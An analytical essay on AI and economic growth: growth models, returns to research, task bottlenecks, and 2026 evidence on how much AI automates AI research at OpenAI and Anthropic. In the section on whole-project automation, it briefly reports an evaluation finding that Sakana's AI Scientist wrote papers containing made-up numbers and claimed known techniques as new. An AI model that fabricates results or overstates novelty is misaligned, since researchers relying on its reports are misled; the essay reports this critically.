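If technology improves by 0.8 per cent a year and capital's share of income is a third, as it is now, output grows by 1.2 per cent a year. If machines did all the work, and capital took 95 per cent of income and land the other 5 per cent, the same technology growth would raise output by 16 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett have an effect of roughly this size in mind when they suggest that growth might become ten times faster or more.

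Growth in this model still depends on technology. If research stopped, growth would eventually stop too, and if research doubled the rate of technological growth, the economy would grow by 32 per cent instead of 16. Broad automation therefore makes research much more valuable in this model.

Trammell and Korinek reach no firm conclusion about the effect of automating research alone. They consider it more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to have a more explosive one, depending largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Barnett therefore favor the kind of automation that is more likely to raise growth substantially, though automating research might raise it more.

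### When researchers are no longer scarce

Researchers were scarce in the past, whatever share of growth came from their work. Trammell and Korinek estimate how quickly AI could change that. If AI could do a researcher's work with as much computation as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, the number of virtual researchers they could run would reach 80 million in two and a half years.

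Erdil and Barnett's concession already implies that the past is a poor guide here, since research would have to contribute several points of growth instead of 0.4. The remaining disagreement is over how much further broad automation could go, and whether it needs a research boom first. Trammell and Korinek think automated research would speed the arrival of machines that can do all other work. A burst of discovery that would otherwise have faded could then lead to permanently faster growth.

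Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a similar objection in *On Not Feeling the AGI* (2025). He argues that broad automation is possible only because of AI research, so some of its value belongs to research. He also argues that the 20 per cent covers only formal research and plausibly ignores compounding, while AI would speed up figuring things out everywhere. Some of the dispute is therefore about where research ends. If an AI running a warehouse discovered a faster way to load lorries, Erdil and Barnett would class that as ordinary work, while Mowshowitz would class it as discovery. Karnofsky's definition of PASTA might be broad enough to include it too.

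But informal discovery can also support Erdil and Barnett's view. Trammell and Korinek suggest that progress may need information that only real economic activity produces. In that case, even a huge number of brilliant virtual researchers would run short of this information until the rest of the economy grew.

### A medical scientist's fourteen tasks

Erdil and Barnett also think AI will automate much of the ordinary workforce before it can automate science. To do a researcher's whole job, AI would have to use software unaided, coordinate with colleagues, complete long projects and handle physical equipment. Other jobs require these abilities too, so AI that had them all could probably do the work of most shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff, and companies would already have used earlier versions in such jobs.

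Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations that rates how important each task is to the job. They then judged whether abstract reasoning, in which they include writing, coding and mathematics, would be enough to do each one.

| Importance | Task (shortened) | Is abstract reasoning enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
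| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments | No |
| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study health and bodily processes | No |
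| 75 | Publish articles | Yes |
| 75 | Apply for grants | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of disease | No |
| 70 | Operate microscopes and other equipment | No |
| 67 | Advise health departments and industry on safety | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and others on medical uses of science | Yes |

Six of the 14 tasks pass, but only one of the five most important does. Still, weighting the tasks by their importance scores lowers the overall proportion only slightly, from 43 to 40 per cent.

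Erdil and Barnett call these labels guesses, and some are debatable. The labels imply that teaching laboratory procedures needs only abstract reasoning while planning a study needs more, which is odd. If planning studies and developing methods were moved into the "yes" column, it would contain eight of the 14 tasks. Only three tasks are plainly manual: handling toxic materials, preparing samples and operating equipment. Human technicians could do those under an AI's direction, which might speed up the field without fully automating it. To see whether other research jobs were similar, Erdil and Barnett had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations. They concluded that much of the work needs a physical presence or complex use of computers.

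The example is much more persuasive for laboratory science than for mathematics or AI research, which don't require anyone to prepare tissue samples. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett mainly argue that AI could not accelerate its own progress for long because there would be too little computing power for experiments.

Companies also may not automate jobs in order of difficulty. AI researchers are expensive to employ, and few regulations require a human to do their work. Research, unlike surgery, can tolerate many failures if a few ideas are very good. AI companies also know their own work better than they know other industries' work. So they could use AI in AI research before it takes over easier jobs elsewhere.

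### Which work AI has entered first

By late 2026 there was some evidence on which kinds of work AI would automate first, most of it from Anthropic, which can see what people do with its Claude models but has a commercial interest in the subject. Trammell and Korinek cite a study of what language models could do in principle, in which scientists and researchers were the most exposed of 11 groups of occupations. Actual use looks different in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, from March 2026, which measures how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude, giving half weight to uses in which Claude only assists. Computer programmers ranked highest, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers were also near the top, at 67 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, were in occupations with no measurable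 use of Claude.

Programming is hard to place in this dispute because it is both an ordinary job in most companies and a large part of AI research. AI companies report using AI heavily for their own programming. Customer service and data entry fit Erdil and Barnett's expectations better.

Laboratory science is behind software development, though its share of AI use has risen. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, scientific tasks rose from 6 per cent of Claude use at the start of 2025 to over 7 per cent by August, while business and financial tasks fell from 6 to 3 per cent. Software development made up more than a third. These are shares, so business use could have grown in absolute terms while its share fell. They also don't measure how much the AI contributed to a discovery.

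AI use was still very uneven across occupations in 2026. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, people in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30 per cent of the Claude users surveyed, roughly their share of Claude use, compared with 4 per cent of US employment. Physical occupations were under-represented. Anthropic also found that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out largely by itself. This weakens one obstacle Erdil and Barnett described in 2025, the difficulty of long projects, but does not help AI do manual work.

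Erdil and Barnett also predicted that waves of disruptive automation would reshape the labour market before AI transformed science or growth. As of March 2026, Anthropic had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. It did find that 22- to 25-year-olds were 14 per cent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant. Growth had not accelerated either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that private business total factor productivity rose by 0.8 per cent in 2025, the same as the long-run average in Erdil and Barnett's essay.

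So far, AI has made the most progress in programming, followed by routine office work, and less in laboratory science. Erdil and Barnett seem more likely to be right about medicine, where AI could take over many ordinary jobs before it can run a laboratory. AI research could easily be an exception, because so much of it is programming.

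## When an automated field speeds up the whole economy

Economists have modeled how much AI could speed up research in one field, and how progress in that field could then speed up the rest of the economy by providing better tools for other fields or money for more research. The results vary greatly by field.

### How fast one field can go

Let *h* be the share of a field's work, measured in time, that people still have to do, and suppose AI does everything else instantly. A project that used to take a year now takes *h* years, so the field speeds up by at most

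1 / *h*

This factor also appears in Kwa's model of AI research, but it applies to any field. If humans still do 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the work, research can speed up by at most 2, 10 or 100 times, so a ten-year programme would take at least five years, one year or about five weeks. Any other delay that AI can't shorten has the same effect, such as the three weeks a cell culture needs to grow.

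If people still do 10 per cent of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast as they did, the project takes 0.10 + 0.90/10 = 0.19 of the old time. That is a speed-up of a little over 5, compared with 10 if the AI's part took no time at all.

Counting tasks is a poor way to estimate *h*. Only three of the 14 tasks on Erdil and Barnett's list for medical scientists were plainly manual, which suggests a limit of nearly 5. But if those three tasks fill half the working week, the limit is 2. *h* can also change once AI arrives. For example, chemists with excellent simulations might skip many of their slow experiments, which would lower *h*.

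### Why ideas get harder to find

A field that does its research ten times as fast doesn't end up with technology ten times as good. Economists often describe the link between effort and progress like this:

growth rate of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ / (level of technology)^β

The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as earlier researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β. In the long run, technology improves by *r* per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort.

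The best-known estimates of *r* come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). Citing these estimates, Trammell and Korinek report that *r* is about one-third for the whole economy, so research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent. Semiconductors are an exception. Their efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months (a version of Moore's Law) while the research workforce grew only a fifth as quickly, which implies an *r* of about 5.

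Some arithmetic on the formula shows what an *r* of one-third would do to an AI-driven research boom. Take λ = 1 and β = 3, with technology growing by 1 per cent a year because research effort grows by 3 per cent. Then let AI make all research in every field ten times as fast overnight. Growth jumps to 10 per cent. But researchers now use up the easy ideas ten times as fast too, so growth drops to about 5 per cent after four years and 3 per cent after ten, and it eventually returns to 1 per cent. Technology ends up 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation for other values of *h* gives:

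| Share of research that stays human | Greatest speed-up | Eventual gain in technology if *r* = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

Some economists could still count a temporary boom as transformative. In the example, growth stays at 3 per cent or more, at least three times its old rate, for about a decade. But it never comes near 30 per cent, and the boom requires AI scientists in every field at once.

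The estimates of *r* are less solid than they look. Economists infer them by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast research inputs have grown, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same method for AI algorithms. But Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If the ratio is one-third, λ could be 1 and β 3, or λ could be 0.1 and β 0.3. The difference hardly matters when research effort grows slowly. But if AI multiplies the effort by ten, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast with the first pair of values and only 26 per cent faster with the second.

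One-third could also be too low. The economists Ekerdt and Wu think the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research, so effective effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers. After correcting for this, they estimate that *r* is about three-fifths. AI wouldn't have the same problem, because a company can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow.

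### When progress pays for more research

Diminishing returns eventually end any one-off speed-up. For faster growth to last, progress has to keep increasing the research effort, which could happen in two main ways.

Automating a field can speed up the whole economy through two feedback loops. The first works through spillovers between fields. Better AI software lets existing chips run more AI researchers, some of whom can design better chips, which then run still more AI researchers. The second works through money. Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output can buy more computers for AI researchers to run on. This second loop is weak when researchers are human, because doubling a country's wealth doesn't double its population.

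Trammell and Korinek work out what the money loop does by itself. As long as people do the research, technology grows in the long run at *r* times the growth rate of the population. If machines do all the research while people remain essential to production, technology grows at

*r* / (1 − *r*)

times the growth rate of the population. With *r* at one-third, the multiplier rises from a third to a half. A population growing by 1 per cent a year would therefore get long-run technology growth of 0.5 per cent instead of 0.33 per cent. That is a modest reward for automating the whole of science, and it is the main reason they conclude that automating research alone may not transform growth. In this version of the model, growth explodes only if *r* is above 1.

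They also describe obstacles that this calculation leaves out. Some experiments can't begin until the previous one has finished, so adding researchers may not speed up research beyond a certain point. Profits could also be a problem, because a company earns money from an invention only until somebody makes a better one, and faster research shortens that period. Trammell and Korinek mention an extreme example from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which invention has two stages. AI speeds up one stage, which shortens the monopoly that companies earn by investing in the other, so they invest less and growth falls.

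On the other hand, a large AI system might work better as a research team than many separate brains that communicate slowly, which would raise λ. It might also combine more existing ideas than a person can keep in mind, which would lower β. Trammell and Korinek don't put probabilities on any of these possibilities.

### A condition for explosive growth

Fields differ so much in their returns that it matters which one AI automates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model in which research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others and in which higher output pays for further research. For an economy with four sectors, growth explodes if

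f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + [r_A / (1 − α)] f_A > 1

Each *f* is the share of a sector's work that AI has automated, and each *r* is the sector's returns to research. The sectors are final output (Y, the ordinary production of goods and services), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A). Labour's share of output is 1 − α.

The formula is easier to understand if we imagine that the amount of work AI can do rises by 1 per cent and then trace the consequences:

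- In software research, total effort rises by f_S per cent, so algorithms improve by r_S f_S per cent, and the existing chips can do that much more AI work.
- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives chips that are r_H f_H per cent better.
- In ordinary production, the extra AI work raises output, and part of the extra output goes into machines that raise it again. The total gain is f_Y per cent, which pays for that many more chips.
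- In other research, technology improves by r_A f_A per cent. Investment then multiplies the effect on output, which is why the formula divides by labour's share.

If these add up to more than 1 per cent, each increase in AI work leads to a larger one and growth keeps accelerating. Below 1 per cent, each increase is smaller than the last and the boost fades. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the same idea in terms of money, with growth becoming explosive when every dollar spent on running AI ultimately brings in more than a dollar of output.

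The values Davidson and colleagues chose give weights of 1 for final output, 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research and 0.53 for all other research. The hardware weight matches Bloom and colleagues' estimate for semiconductors. The weight for all other research is close to what Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies, since one-third divided by a labour share of 0.6 to 0.67 gives 0.50 to 0.56.

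The sums in this table are arithmetic on the formula with those weights:

| What AI automates | Sum | Does growth explode? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All software research | 1 | No, but it only just falls short |
| 20% of hardware research | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | No, but anything above 20% is enough |
| All other research | 0.53 | No |
| All ordinary production | 1 | No, but any automated research tips it over |
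| All other research and 10% of hardware research | 0.53 + 0.5 = 1.03 | Yes, barely |
| 5% of every sector | 0.38 | No |
| All software research and 5% of every other sector | 1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33 | Yes |

Davidson and colleagues also simulated the last case. When they calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, it reached a singularity, the date at which output in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Hardware research supplies 0.25 of the 0.33 that the other sectors contribute, so the result depends heavily on AI doing a small part of the work of designing and improving chips.

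If AI scientists took over every science outside computing, including biology, medicine, chemistry and materials, but did nothing else, they would provide only about half of what an explosion needs, whereas automating a little more than a fifth of hardware research would be enough.

### What the condition leaves open

The condition doesn't date the explosion. In the earlier example of the 1,000 AI researchers, the total time stayed under two years only because the first halving of costs took one year. If it had taken a decade, the limit would have been twenty years. Growth explodes in both cases, and only a simulation with further assumptions, like the one that produced the six years, can tell them apart. (In reality, a shortage of land, energy or something else would presumably slow growth long before output became infinite.)

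The weights are also uncertain, and changing them within a plausible range can reverse the conclusions. Researchers dispute whether r_S is above or below 1. If it were 0.6, full automation of software research plus 5 per cent elsewhere would add up to 0.93, and growth would not explode. But automating a little over 6 per cent elsewhere, instead of 5, would restore the explosion, so the result is less fragile than it first seems.

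Trammell and Korinek warn that the estimate of 5 for hardware assumes the chip industry has gained nothing from progress in other industries, which is unlikely to be exactly true. If r_H were 2, AI would have to automate half of hardware research instead of a fifth. But the figure for other research could be too low. With Ekerdt and Wu's figure of three-fifths and a labour share of 0.6, the weight of other research would rise from 0.53 to 1, level with software research.

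Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by two of the model's authors, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The odds are about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are judgments, but they fit the formula fairly well, since software is right at the threshold and hardware is well past it.

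A more basic limitation is that the formula has no separate weights for individual sciences such as biology and materials research, which it groups under "all other research". If every science in that group had the same returns, each would account for only a fraction of the 0.53. A science with unusually high returns could contribute more than its size suggests, but the formula would not show this. The formula also has no separate term for discoveries in one science that directly help another, such as a new material that makes better chips possible.

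### When one slow task holds back the rest

With the same weights, automating about 14 per cent of every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth. There is reason to be suspicious of this result, because computers and other machines have already taken over much work without causing such growth.

The small number comes from an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The simple formula corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At that value, enough progress on the automated tasks can always make up for slow progress on the others, but below 1 it can't. For example, a laboratory that can test only ten drug candidates a week gains very little from an AI that proposes a million.

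Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 paper models this, and Trammell and Korinek present a simple form of the model. Production consists of many tasks. Machines can do some of them, only people can do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, all the workers move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. If machines are plentiful and the elasticity is 0.3, each such halving multiplies output by about 2.7. At an elasticity of zero, it would multiply output by 2, which is the 1/*h* limit again.

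Automating any fixed share of tasks, even 95 per cent, gives one large gain and then stops helping. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so that the human share falls from 20 per cent to 10 and then to 5, output grows steadily. Growth explodes only if automation keeps advancing quickly towards every task. Davidson and colleagues reach a compatible result: bottlenecks don't overturn their conclusion if automation advances fast enough. But this requirement is much stronger than the 5 per cent in their headline case might suggest.

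Decent evidence suggests that the elasticity is below 1. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, notes in the slides for a talk (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) that he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early 1970s. Yet information technology makes up only a few per cent of the economy, because its prices fell so quickly. If computing could easily have replaced everything else, people would have spent a much larger share of their money on it.

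### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

The most detailed attempt to measure these bottlenecks is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, who call them weak links. They begin by asking what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

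(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They apply this to software, which is about 2 per cent of GDP, and to half of all paid labour, a rough stand-in for the work a person can do at a computer. Paid labour accounts for about two-thirds of GDP, so half of that labour accounts for about a third.

| Elasticity | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
| --- | --- | --- |
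| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At 0.3, the elasticity they prefer, infinitely productive cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth. This estimate leaves out two things. First, the formula doesn't let the people whom AI replaces move into other work. If they all did, and were as good at it as those already there, they would double the labour available for the remaining human tasks, and the same elasticity would give a gain of nearly 50 per cent. Second, the calculation treats software as an ordinary product. Davidson and colleagues give software research so much weight because better algorithms supply more AI workers to every other sector, and the 2 per cent doesn't include that effect.

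The case for rapid growth is weaker in the long run. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for decades at least, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten or rewiring an old building. If machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks but could never do the other 5 per cent, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ / (1 − σ)) under their formula, or about 3.6 if the elasticity σ is 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 per cent.

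They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in the US private business sector rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, while the share of income going to the owners of capital rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. If the elasticity had been 1 and all tasks equally important, capital's share of income would have risen as much as machines' share of tasks. They also find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

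The weakest part of this history is the automation estimates, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, though the general pattern of machines improving quickly and people slowly seems believable.

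Jones and Tonetti finally let the model run forward, with AI automating the production of both goods and ideas. They consider two futures:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075.
- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth explodes. Even then, incomes don't become infinite until around 2060.

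These figures come from a March 2026 draft and differ from those in the January draft. In January, Jones and Tonetti had machines improving at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and output 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. They warn in both drafts that the results may change. Both drafts show growth accelerating slowly, because the remaining human tasks hold it back until automation is nearly complete. Jones writes in the paper accompanying his talk that growth speeds up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

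"Slow" is relative, however. In the faster future in the May slides, growth climbs to 13 per cent a year, far above anything a rich country has sustained. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, gives 2040 as the date for that rate. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

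There are two main reasons for the contrast with the six-year singularity. First, Davidson and colleagues start their headline case with software research already fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti have automation spread gradually through the economy at rates based on past experience. Second, in Jones and Tonetti's model all ideas go into a single stock with returns of one-third, and a single process automates research and ordinary production together. No field can advance faster than the others, so the model can't show what would happen if AI took over chip research in 2030 but people still ran kindergartens until 2080. Davidson and colleagues designed their model for that kind of question, but their answer depends on AI continuing to remove the slow steps in the few fields with high returns.

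## AI research: how much of it AI now does

In Davidson and colleagues' model, the six-year singularity starts with AI already doing all software research. AI companies had not reached that point by late 2026. AI wrote more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, and the typical researcher at OpenAI used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) every day. But people still chose what to work on, and in an independent test, agents that completed all the engineering did not produce research that experts would accept.

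### The parts of the job

The US occupations database that Erdil and Barnett used for medical scientists is too vague for AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company has 15 tasks, the first of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks, which it groups into six phases:

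| Phase | Work it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and chips |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions |

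The researchers at Epoch AI split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how much current AI automates each one:

| Level | What AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
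| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

They admit that the ratings are quite subjective. The list also describes how people do research now, and AI might not need to do everything on it. For example, a team of AI systems may not need a memo summarising the week's findings. New tasks will also appear. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect people to spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

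AI has gone furthest in the building phase. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a report on the company's filing for a stock market listing. Code suits AI well, Redwood Research explains, because when results are easy to check, an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes, so a few bad decisions do little harm. For example, an AI writing a fast version of a new model architecture can compare it on a small scale with a slow version that is known to work. Speeding up a full-size training run is much harder to check, because only another expensive run would show whether the change did any damage.

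In the running phase, agents at OpenAI are good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that agents are used notably more to monitor runs. But monitoring a large training run takes rules of thumb and quick interventions, and Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does it. In the analysis phase, AI already draws charts and finds patterns across many runs.

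The evidence is thinnest for the first two phases. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts at it. Choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, though. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. (Volume of text is a poor measure of planning, since a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence and the code for it thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states plainly that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.)

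### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks and direct the work, so the intern does much less than an AI scientist would.

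In OpenAI's own figures for the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This excludes failed tasks, so the agents finished an even smaller share of all attempted tasks alone. If they had succeeded at 70 per cent of such tasks, for instance, they would have completed fewer than 35 per cent without help. These tasks are also shorter than the few days specified in the definition of the intern.

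The success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may well include much of the vaguer work, which agents tend to do worst.

Anthropic's claim covers a larger share of the job. The company created an index that applies Epoch AI's scale to its own research, and reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* puts the share at or above the "collaborates" level at over 90 per cent, and reports that Claude did not reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

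Even at the "leads" level, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might rate Claude's contribution too highly or miss work that people do away from their computers, such as talking a colleague out of a bad idea.

The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent also partly reflects how the index works, because it counts each task as either "led" or not. If Claude was just below the threshold on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them above it by August. But generous marking alone can't easily explain a rise this large unless the marking became much more generous over those six months. OpenAI's rising success rates also suggest real improvement.

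We can't tell from either claim how much faster the research went. People in the field often use "automation" loosely. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, applies the word to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research, which would include a good autocomplete tool. Some of the experts regarded AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

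### Attempts to automate a whole project

A system that can do each step of a research project might still fail at the whole project. The best-known early attempt to automate an entire project is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in a 2024 paper by Lu and colleagues. People gave the system a small working program in some area of machine learning. A language model then proposed ideas, searched the literature to see whether they were new, changed the program, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce. A second automated system reviewed the papers and rated some of them good enough for a leading conference.

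Beel and colleagues were less impressed when they tested the system for their 2025 paper *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It also proposed well-known techniques as new ones, because its literature search did little more than look up keywords. Its papers cited few sources, mostly old ones, and some contained made-up numbers. Even so, Beel and colleagues thought it remarkable that a system could produce a complete paper so cheaply with so little human help.

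Sakana's second version no longer needed a starting program written by people. In 2025 the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

The result showed that AI could write a paper that passed some human peer review. But workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, two of the three papers did not pass, and Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger number. Sakana judged none of them good enough for the main conference. Workshop peer review is a fairly weak test of whether a finding is valuable, since many accepted papers never influence later work.

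By 2026, coding errors were no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But for every one of those papers, someone had already chosen the question and designed the experiment.

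Open-ended projects are harder to test, because nobody can write the marking scheme in advance. CRUX, a group at Princeton led by Sayash Kapoor, has tried to do it by giving agents long, messy tasks and reading the logs of what they did. Its members argue that benchmarks can "both overstate and understate deployed capability", since they favour tasks that a computer can mark. In the group's first study, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The whole exercise cost about $1,000, but the development cost only $25 and took 45 minutes.

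In the second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that human authors had already worked on for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The human papers weren't public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, which Sakana's first system often couldn't do, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's model.

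Two questions are a tiny sample. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach, though they were probably the people best able to spot a shallow answer. The study was also done before OpenAI released its stronger GPT-6 Astra. It is still the most relevant evidence here, because the judges assessed the research itself, while a benchmark like CORE-Bench checks only whether the code ran correctly.

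In an informal test at Redwood Research, agents were set to improve a piece of AI technology that was already well optimised. The test's author estimated that they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of a strong professional's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing which to investigate and dividing their time between them, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. On some simple safety projects, he got around the agents' bad judgment by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would, which included a lot of work of little value and only makes sense while the extra work is cheap.

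### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Measures of activity show a large change in AI research. According to Anthropic's filing, average code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. At OpenAI, agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour by mid-August, and researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The median researcher there used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

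Yet Anthropic has said that it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Both can be true for several reasons.

Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If it used to take 40 per cent of their time, even instant coding would make a project only about 1.7 times as fast. The 45-fold increase in code probably doesn't mean that even coding is 45 times as fast, because AI may write longer programs than people would, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

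The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code had become the constraint at Anthropic by the middle of the year. In October 2026 the company published a study of its own workforce. Agents that employees direct interactively spend around 80 per cent of each session waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

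A Russian news report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week. It also warns against treating an agent's running time as useful work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point about OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays, which measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent spends six hours on the wrong approach, those hours still count toward the total.

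Computing power also limits progress, since researchers who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a week still have to wait for chips to run it on. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures AI by how much it speeds up research labour rather than overall progress, because overall progress also depends on how much computing power holds the work back. OpenAI cautions that its supply of computing power was growing significantly while the number of experiments per researcher rose, so the rise is not all due to agents.

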